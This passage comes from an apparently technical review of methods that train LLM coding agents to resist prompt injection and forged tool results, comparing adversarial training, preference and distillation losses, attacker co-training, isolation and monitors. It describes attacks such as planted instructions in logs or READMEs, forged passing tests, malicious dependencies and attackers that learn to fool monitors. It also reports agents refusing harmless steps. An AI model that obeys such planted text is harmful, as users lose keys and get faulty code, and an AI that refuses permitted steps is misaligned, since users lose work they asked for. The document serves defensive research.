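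Chen and colleagues address this problem by mixing clean and noisy attempts in training. When they added noise to every attempt, the smaller model succeeded in 13.3% of noisy delivery tasks, compared with 16.0% after training without noise and 21.5% with the full recipe. Its success rate on clean delivery tasks also fell, from 21.3% after training without noise to 14.8%. Plain adversarial training similarly hurt the performance of simulated robots.

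### Random errors and chosen errors

Domain randomisation improves average performance, but security depends on the worst case. Let *J*(π, ν) be the expected reward of policy π when disturbance ν affects its observations. Training on random noise looks for

max over π of the average of *J*(π, ν), with ν drawn from the noise distribution,

while protection against an attacker requires

max over π of the minimum of *J*(π, ν), over every ν available to the attacker.

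An attacker looks for the agent's weaknesses, whereas random noise is independent of them. Suppose an agent can encounter ten kinds of false result. Nine are common and together make up 99% of the training noise, while the tenth, a forged pass message for a particular kind of subtle bug, makes up 1%.

| | Before noise training | After noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Success on each of the nine common kinds | 60% | 90% |
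| Success on the tenth kind | 10% | 10% |
| Average success under random noise | 59.5% | 89.2% |
| Success against an attacker who uses the tenth kind | 10% | 10% |

Average robustness has risen by almost 30 points, but the attacker succeeds as often as before. Training gives the agent little reward for closing the gap, because even perfect performance on the tenth kind would raise the average by only 0.9 points.

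Relaxed definitions of robustness can hide the same problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, study noise inside the model, such as rounding errors from compressing it. They call a policy robust if there is at most a small probability β that its performance falls far below its average under noise. This definition is sensible for accidental noise, but an attacker will look for the cases where performance does fall that far.

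An experiment by Yan and colleagues supports the distinction. They added noise to the summaries that their guard model, a defence, uses to decide whether a tool call is safe. At a low noise level, the guard scored 70.6 with random noise on all cases and 56.6 with noise aimed only at the harmful ones. At the highest level, it scored 57.3 and 29.1. The noise was added to numerical features rather than text, so these figures don't show how large the effect would be for a coding agent.

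Training with random errors also teaches the agent to check results by rerunning tests. This exposes most random errors, as it does with flaky tests, but if a forged result repeats, rerunning the test only makes the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

Noise training can make attacks harder to find because it removes some of the easy ones. But a higher score under random noise is not evidence that the training has removed the worst attack.

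### Paying for checks that help

To learn to check its tools usefully, an agent needs a second source of information that the inserted errors do not reach, such as a clean machine for running the tests. Yang and colleagues may have seen no clear benefit from GRPO with false search results because their agent lacked such a source. A warning that tools may be unreliable is a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues added one to the prompt and saw only modest gains.

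A suitable reward could be

*R* = *r* − *cn* − *fa*

where *r* is 1 if untampered hidden tests pass and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of checks, and *a* is the number of honest results that the agent wrongly rejects. The constants *c* and *f* set the cost of a check and of a false alarm. If a result is false with probability *q*, and believing a false result lowers the chance of success by *d*, a reliable check pays for itself when *qd* > *c*. With *d* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.02, that means *q* above 2.5%. If false results are rarer than that in training, even this reward teaches the agent to believe them.

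The noise therefore has to be frequent enough to make checking worthwhile but not so frequent that learning fails. In the earlier example about checking, forged failures in about 4% of test runs were enough, just inside the range that Wu and colleagues found harmless. But the failures they studied were obvious, and silent errors at the same rate could do more damage.

Related systems already factor tool use into the reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes rewards that combine the correctness of an answer with the resources used to retrieve evidence. *LocalAgent* (2026) uses GRPO to train an agent to decide when to verify. A valid tool call earns a bonus on examples that the model can solve only with tools, and a small penalty on examples it can solve without them. Failed or repeated calls earn the least. A bonus for each check could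 encourage useless checks, so correct answers should remain the main source of reward, as in *LocalAgent*.

Two results suggest that it is worth training agents to decide when to check. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), mathematical agents that received false tool results reached 100% accuracy when they had to reflect on each result, but 80% when verification was optional, partly because they verified too rarely. *VeriCUA* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge whether another agent had completed a task on a computer by probing the environment for evidence. The trained model was right 74.1% of the time on average, compared with 69.6% for the same method with prompting alone. Neither experiment trained a coding agent to question its own tests.

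### Distrust of honest tools

Too many bad results can teach an agent to abandon a tool. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with search engines of different quality. When the engine returned random passages, the model soon stopped searching. With a weak but real engine, it searched more often to make up for the poor results. With the best engine, it searched a moderate number of times and answered the most questions correctly.

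A model is right to stop using a search engine that returns random passages, but the danger is that it keeps this habit when the tool works. The study did not test this for the model trained on random passages. The model trained with the weak engine did adapt when given Google Search, answering 54.0% of one set of factual questions correctly, compared with 60.3% for the model trained with the best engine. It did slightly better than that model on a set of science questions. *Search-R1* suggests a milder version of the same problem, in which irrelevant passages among the search results make a model less likely to use what it retrieves.

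Agents that over-learn distrust may also check too much. In the checking-cost example, acting at once was the better choice when the tests were accurate. Developers therefore need to test agents with accurate tools as well as false ones. But caution does not always do much harm. In *ToolGate* (2026), a tool falsely reported to an agent that an object in an image was absent. A sceptical prompt raised the agent's belief in what it could see from 0.142 to 0.461, and its belief stayed at about 0.99 when the tool was accurate.

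The penalty for false alarms works only if training includes accurate results that look wrong, such as a real test failure after a patch that seemed certain to work. If every surprising result in training is false, the agent can earn full reward by rejecting them all. It would then dismiss real failures more readily, and the coding agents in *FEATUREARC* already explained away most of their failing tests.

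## Training against an attacker

Adversarial training replaces random errors with text that makes the current agent fail. It aims to improve worst-case rather than average performance, which makes it a min-max problem. The inner maximization finds the text that most harms the current agent, out of all the text the channel can carry. The outer minimization changes the agent to reduce that harm.

Nobody can search every possible text, so in practice the inner part is the best attack a search finds within its budget. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fastest gradient-based attack methods need about a minute of GPU time per example. Other searches use less compute by having one language model write attacks and another score them. If the search is weak, the agent learns to resist only weak attacks, as the simulated robots did.

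The reward must also depend on whether the agent completes the user's task. A chatbot can refuse a malicious user, but an agent that finds a planted instruction in a log has to ignore the instruction and still use the log. An agent that stops working whenever it sees something odd would have a very low attack success rate but would fail to finish the user's task.

### Fixed injections

The first training defences did not search for attacks. StruQ gave untrusted text a separate message type and fine-tuned models to ignore instructions inside it. SecAlign kept this separation but used DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chen and colleagues describe how its successor, Meta-SecAlign, builds these pairs. It takes an ordinary instruction with accompanying data and uses a fixed template to insert a second instruction into the data. The preferred answer is the undefended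 model's response without the second instruction, and the rejected answer is its response to the second instruction alone.

This training works very well against attacks similar to those it used. On a test with single questions, it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 98.1% to 1.8%. But a search with up to 800 attempts per question still succeeded 89.1% of the time, and the trained attacker PISmith succeeded 95.1% of the time with ten attempts.

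Fixed attacks can even make the weaker of two defences look stronger. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two ways of teaching a model to treat a prompt with a planted instruction like the clean prompt. The first trains the model to give the same answer it gives to the clean prompt. The second trains it to match the internal activations it has on the clean prompt, at the last few tokens before it starts to reason. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against the first method and 29.6% against the second. Attackers trained against each defended model succeeded 57.4% of the time against the first method and 37.0% against the second.

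### Reinforcement learning on instruction priority

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* puts an adaptive attacker inside the training loop. It ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. The model should follow an instruction only if it is compatible with all higher-ranked instructions. Each training task contains an easy rule from a high-ranked source, such as answering in a certain format, and a slot for a conflicting message from a lower-ranked source.

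An attacker model proposes a message, tests it on the current version of the model in training, and uses the grade to revise it, repeating this until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times, a short program grades each answer, and reinforcement learning updates the model. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks become harder over time because it always tests them on the latest model.

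With this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged more attempts per task against the trained model (52, compared with 33). On an internal set of fixed prompt injections against agents, resistance rose from 44% to 100%. Because those injections were fixed, the 100% is weak evidence of resistance to attackers who adapt. When OpenAI froze the trained model and trained an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate on the priority tasks rose throughout the attacker's training.

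A model could also earn reward by refusing everything that looks suspicious, so some tasks contain harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and refusing them counts as failure. Without these tasks, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. With the full recipe, the share of chat comparisons that GPT-5-Mini won against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

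### A better reference point for preference training

Chen and colleagues trace part of Meta-SecAlign's weakness to the DPO loss. For each example, the loss is −log σ(*m*), where σ is the logistic function and

*m* = β log[ π_θ(*y*⁺ | *x′*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x′*) ] − β log[ π_θ(*y*⁻ | *x′*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x′*) ]

Here *x′* is the input with the planted instruction, *y*⁺ the preferred answer, *y*⁻ the rejected one, π₀ the undefended model, and β a constant. The formula measures progress relative to the undefended model's behaviour on the attacked input, which is the behaviour that training should remove.

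An ideal model would respond to *x′* as the undefended model responds to the clean input *x*. No such model exists, but the trainer built *x′* from *x*, so it can get the ideal model's responses to the training examples by running the undefended model on *x*. SecPO therefore replaces *x′* with *x* in the two denominators of the loss and leaves the rest unchanged.

On any one example, the gradients of both losses point in the same direction, and their size is proportional to σ(−*m*). Suppose β is 0.1 and a planted instruction shifts the undefended model's log-odds by 30 towards the wrong answer. When training has undone exactly that shift, *m* is 3 for DPO and 0 for SecPO, so σ(−*m*) is 0.05 for DPO and 0.5 for SecPO. DPO has therefore nearly stopped training on this example when the model has only returned to the preference it had without the planted instruction, with no margin against a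 stronger attack.

The second change is a search for stronger attacks, which runs for 30 rounds on each training example. In each round, one model proposes eight rewrites of the planted instruction, the latest checkpoint answers them, and a judge model picks the most successful. The best of the 240 attempts becomes the training example. This took 18 hours on 16 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and colleagues then reused the saved attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows how often the 800-attempt search succeeded on single questions.

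| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed injections | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| DPO on searched injections | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| SecPO on searched injections | 12.3% | 13.3% |

Both changes matter, and the improved loss matters more for the model trained on second-hand attacks. The protection carried over to agent tasks, although the training data contained none. On 80 cases from AgentDojo, the same kind of search succeeded 78.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO.

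### Learning from a teacher with clean observations

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, do without the rejected answer. A frozen copy of the model acts as teacher and solves a task with clean tool output, while the system records the probabilities *qᵢ* that the teacher gives to each next token. The student reads the same history *h′ᵢ*, sometimes with a planted instruction added, and training minimises

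Σᵢ KL( *qᵢ* ‖ π_θ(· | *h′ᵢ*) )

The self-distillation loss is zero only if the student matches the teacher's probabilities both with and without the attack. DPO trains the model to prefer one of two answers, but doesn't train it to keep its behavior the same on clean input. When the methods were compared on identical data, the model's answers to harmless questions diverged from the original model's 29 times less after self-distillation than after DPO, and 44 times less than after imitation.

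After training, the success rate of fixed attacks on Gemma-4-12B in AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks the model completed when there was no attack fell by one percentage point. Dhouib and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the trained model.

### One full round of CoER

The remaining designs train an attacker model as well as the agent. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains the two together, both starting from Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker first imitates successful attacks by two stronger models, because it would otherwise succeed too rarely to learn. A round of reinforcement learning then runs as follows.

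1. The system draws a user's task, a goal for the attacker and the places in tool output where the attacker may write. It also draws an opponent. Sometimes the two current models meet, and sometimes one of them meets an earlier, frozen version of the other. The agent also gets some tasks with fixed attacks or none.
2. The agent starts work. When a tool reply contains one of those places, the attacker sees its goal, the surrounding text, the agent's visible actions and its own earlier attempts. It writes a text, and the system inserts it into the reply.
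3. The agent continues the same task, so later texts can respond to what it did. The attacker can use each place once and gets no further turns after it succeeds.
4. Separate programs check whether the attacker's goal came about and whether the agent completed the user's task.
5. The attacker earns 1 for success, 0.05 for a failed attempt in the right format and 0 otherwise. The agent earns 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without completing it, and −1 if the attack succeeds.
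6. PPO updates each current model that took part, using only the tokens that this model wrote.

For each token, the update increases

min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε⁻, 1 + ε⁺) *A* )

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and *A* is its advantage. The limits ε⁻ and ε⁺ keep a single update from changing the model too much. Each side has its own critic, a network that estimates the reward to expect at each point, so tokens in the same attempt can have different advantages. In GRPO they would all have the same one.

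CoER has no convergence test for deciding when to stop training. Zhang and colleagues chose the checkpoint at step 430, where the agent's training reward was highest. This criterion is weak because the reward depends on the current opponents and also rises when the attacker gets worse.

This co-training lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3% to 25.8%, and a final stage lowered it to 0.2%. In that stage, saved attackers targeted two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the agent learned to imitate 5,760 records in which these models had completed their tasks safely. In a controlled comparison, the original model had an attack success rate of 15.0% after imitating records collected under fixed attacks, and 6.0% after imitating records collected under the trained attackers. When the co-trained agent imitated the latter records, the rate was 0.25%.

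Co-training therefore helped, but most of the improvement came from imitating GLM-5.2, which was already nearly immune, with an attack success rate of 0.4%. A developer whose own model is the most robust available has no such teacher. The final agent's 0.2% rate also depends on the attacker. When GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks in another benchmark, AgentLAB, they succeeded 14.1% of the time against the final agent, down from 37.4% before training.

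### What the rewards encourage

Two other systems combine safety and task success differently. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) first trains an attacker against the frozen original agent, then trains the agent on the attacks the attacker found. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) trains the attacker and the agent together with GRPO. The table shows the agent's reward for each outcome of an attacked task.

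| Outcome | CoER | PIPETTE | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, user's task completed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attack fails, task not completed | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack succeeds, task completed | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack succeeds, task not completed | −1 | 0 | −2 |

In AgentSafeEvo, an agent that leaks a password and fixes the bug gets the same reward as one that safely gives up. CoER gives the leaking agent a much lower reward than the one that stops. Suppose that continuing leads to a successful attack with probability *p* and otherwise to a completed task, while stopping is safe. Under CoER, the expected reward is 1 − 2*p* for continuing and −0.2 for stopping, so stopping earns more only when *p* exceeds 0.6, which is far too high a threshold for an agent with access to production keys.

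PIPETTE's outcome reward is the same for an agent that obeyed the attacker as for one that gave up. He et al. add a finer signal by computing the probability of each of the agent's tokens twice, once with a note telling the agent to ignore the planted instruction and once with a note telling it to obey. Tokens that are more likely under the first note earn extra reward. When there was no attack, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of AgentDojo tasks after this training, compared with 59.8% after training on the outcome reward alone and 61.9% before either.

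The attacker's reward also needs careful design, because a more successful attacker can be a worse one to train against. He et al. compared two earlier attackers on Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 68.8% of the training cases and RL-Hammer only 33.4%. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the agent still lost 19 of 40 new test cases (47.5%) to the attacker that beat it most often, compared with 11 (27.5%) after training on RL-Hammer's attacks. PISmith's additional successes seem to have come from rewording a few strategies. PIPETTE therefore gives a successful attack a larger reward when a growing catalogue of known strategies does not explain it. Training on PIPETTE's attacks reduced the agent's losses to its most successful attacker to 20%.

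AgentSafeEvo's attacker writes the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool output, and its reward is the negative of the agent's average reward. It can therefore earn a high reward by writing impossible tasks, from which the agent learns nothing. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to tasks on which the agent's attempts vary in quality. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) avoids it more directly, in a simulated web browser, by replaying a run in which the agent succeeded, inserting the attack, and rewarding the attacker only if the agent now fails. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's completion rate on tasks attacked by an unfamiliar model from 23.0% to 30.7%, so the agent still failed most of them.

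### Results side by side

Each pair of percentages shows results before and after training. The results come from AgentDojo unless noted. CoER's results combine AgentDojo with AgentDyn, where outside text sometimes contains instructions that the agent has to follow.

| Method and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Attempts allowed | Software tasks |
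|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign, Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7 → 87.6 | 26.9 → 2.2 | 81.3 → 78.8 | 800 | Some, in another benchmark |
| SecPO, Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7 → 90.7 | 26.9 → 0.0 | 81.3 → 8.8 | 800 | Some, in another benchmark |
| IH-Challenge, GPT-5-Mini | 83 → 83 (science questions) | 56 → 0 (OpenAI's own test) | 36.2 → 11.7 (human attackers) | No fixed limit; averages of 33 and 52 | Adaptive test used short text tasks |
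| RAISED, Gemma-4-12B | 84.5 → 83.5 | 39.5 → 1.0 | Not tested | – | GitHub tasks in AgentDyn |
| PIPETTE, Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2 → 41.2 | 13.5 → 0.4 | 17.5 → 2.5 | 248 | GitHub tasks in training |
| CoER, Qwen3.5-9B | 77.9 → 80.5 | 13.1 → 0.4 | 41.3 → 0.2 | One run, several injections | GitHub tasks in AgentDyn |
| AgentSafeEvo, Qwen3-8B | 66.1 → 66.0 (function calls) | 22.2 → 6.2 | 92.6 → 49.8 (its own attacker) | One | Not reported separately |

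The adaptive figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the attackers differ so much. SecPO was tested against a search run by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and PIPETTE against one run by a 4-billion-parameter model. On larger models, PIPETTE reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B. CoER's rate was 0.2% for a single run, but rose to 5.0% with eight attempts by four saved attackers. SecPO's 8.8% may well be the stronger result, since it was measured after 800 attempts.

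In AgentSafeEvo, the final attacker still won about half of its games against the final agent. The agent therefore remained vulnerable, but the attacker's continued ability to find successful attacks suggests that the training process was working well.

None of the main results isolates test output, compiler errors or logs. They show that training can make agents much harder to hijack through tool output in general, but not whether it would also shrink the gap between channels that Fu and colleagues measured.

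### Commercial models

A developer can protect its largest models with filters and other safeguards as well as such training, so outside tests measure their combined effect. On DTaP-Bench, a collection of realistic agent tasks with fixed but strong planted instructions, Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 20.8% for GPT-5.5 in the agent program OpenClaw. The benchmark's creators reported 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The much smaller SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B had a rate of 7.6% in a third agent program. The agent program alone can change these rates a great deal, so they allow only a rough comparison.

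In the CoER evaluation, adaptive attacks succeeded only 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.4, but the attacker had trained against a different, much smaller model. Attackers trained in stages have done far better against OpenAI's newer models.

Some of what makes commercial models robust also makes them less useful. Chen and colleagues found that on AgentDyn without attacks, GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 only 70.0%, largely because Opus refused harmless steps.

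### When the log is right to give instructions

Most of these methods require the text that the agent should ignore to be identified in advance. SecPO assumes that every piece of input is correctly labeled as trusted or untrusted, and it excludes cases where the agent should follow an instruction in untrusted data because it fits the user's request. Coding agents routinely face such cases, for example when a test log contains an instruction to regenerate an outdated file.

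Dhouib and colleagues found that defensive training can damage an agent's ability to follow directions in tool output when the user's task requires it. In one example, the user tells an agent to change a password without asking for further help, and a tool reply requests a verification code, which the agent can look up. The original model looks it up and finishes. The defensively trained model stops and asks the user for the code, because its training had often punished it for following directions in tool output and rarely rewarded it for doing so.

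The drop in completion rate varies by model and method. On AgentDyn without attacks, SecAlign++, the recipe behind Meta-SecAlign, lowered Gemma's completion rate from 61.7% to 45.6%, while RAISED kept it at 60.0%. SecAlign++ lowered the rate of Nemotron, another open model, only from 25.0% to 22.2%. Chen and colleagues measured a rise from 71.7% to 76.7% for Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3.6-27B. The benchmark has only 60 such tasks, so that rise amounts to three tasks, but Gemma's loss with SecAlign++ amounts to about ten.

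RAISED avoids most of the loss by including training tasks in which a tool reply reveals a necessary next step. These tasks teach the agent that directions in tool output can be legitimate. The training does less to teach the agent which directions are legitimate, because the model that writes the training attacks is not given the user's request and so cannot fit the attacks closely to the task.

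Chen and colleagues found that many of the attacks that still beat SecPO presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, the user wanted a Python installation repaired, and the project's README required an additional program with weak cryptography. The agent wrote and ran the program and also completed the repair. The agent completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, so a developer who checks only whether the task succeeded would miss more than half of them.

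PIPETTE teaches a more precise rule. Before each step, the agent checks that every planned action serves a goal the user authorised. Tool output may supply facts for that goal but may not add a new one. The rule covers the README attack, since nobody had asked for the additional program. It does not cover a log that lists a malicious package as the missing dependency, because installing the dependency serves the user's goal. The agent would have to check the package name against the project's list of dependencies to notice the attack. Fu and colleagues' login keys present the same problem.

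CoER doesn't need a blanket rule against following instructions in observations, because its agent loses reward whenever it ignores an instruction that the task requires. How well the agent learns to distinguish legitimate instructions from attacks closely fitted to the task depends on how often each occurs in its training tasks.

### Why false results remain

SecPO and RAISED both train the model to respond to an attacked observation as it would to the clean one. This is possible for a planted instruction, because the genuine content is still there beside it, but not for a forged test result that replaces the genuine content.

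Suppose a RAISED-style teacher always sees true results. It submits its patch after a pass and keeps editing after a failure. The student sees a pass message in every case, but 20% of these messages are forged. The loss is lowest when the student submits with probability 0.8 and keeps editing with probability 0.2, whether or not the message is genuine. The student learns how common forgeries are in training but not how to detect them. The teacher would have to demonstrate a strategy that works without access to the true results, such as rerunning the test on a separate machine before deciding.

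Reinforcement learning could reward such a check, as noise training does for tool errors, if the attacker can forge results during training and the final score stays accurate. AgentSafeEvo comes closest to this setup because false information is one of its six kinds of attack, but its main results do not report that kind separately. Chen and colleagues list false bug reports as a problem for future research. These reports lead an agent to a harmful action without giving it any instruction.

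### Limits outside the model

A developer can also restrict what the attacker's text can influence, regardless of how the model responds to it. CaMeL splits the agent into two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the outside text and extracts the values the plan needs, but it cannot call tools. The attacker cannot write anything the first model reads, so that model's perturbation set has only one element, but the attacker can still supply false values for the plan.

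He and colleagues compared CaMeL with PIPETTE under fixed attacks on AgentDojo.

| | Attacks succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no defence | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| with CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| with PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 13.5% | 33.1% | 40.2% |
| with CaMeL | 1.3% | 28.0% | 41.2% |
| with PIPETTE | 0.4% | 39.1% | 41.2% |

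PIPETTE does better in nearly every comparison. But its protection depends on learned behaviour that a stronger attack might defeat, while CaMeL's restriction on the plan holds regardless of what the text contains.

The table shows a modest loss of capability, but the loss would probably be larger for debugging than for AgentDojo's office and travel tasks. An agent cannot fully plan a repair until it sees why the test fails, and each new failure changes the next step. Letting the planner read the test output allows the attacker to influence it again, but without that output the agent can do little more than carry out a fixed list of edits and tests. Stricter isolation can reduce capability far more, as the strict data tracking in Choi and colleagues' tests did.

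A second model that checks the agent's output is less restrictive. In OpenAI's test with human attackers, such a monitor lowered the attack success rate against the trained GPT-5-Mini from 11.7% to 7.1%. It also slowed the progress of an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, though an attacker can learn to fool the monitor too.

Other limits reduce the damage without changing the agent's decisions. An agent without network access cannot send a stolen key anywhere, and one whose credentials cover a single project cannot change another. But these limits also stop the agent from downloading a package or querying the service it is supposed to debug, unless the developer approves each exception. Sandboxes also sometimes fail, so Chen and colleagues recommend combining them with robust models and separate detectors.

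None of these restrictions stops a coding agent from delivering a faulty patch after a forged passing test result, because delivering patches is its job. The developer can run the final tests on a machine that neither the agent nor the attacker can alter. The perturbation set for that observation then contains only the true result. This takes more computing time and works only for software that the developer can reproduce on that machine. If a failure occurs only on another team's live service, the agent has to rely on that service's reports, but the developer can still limit which actions the agent may take based on them.
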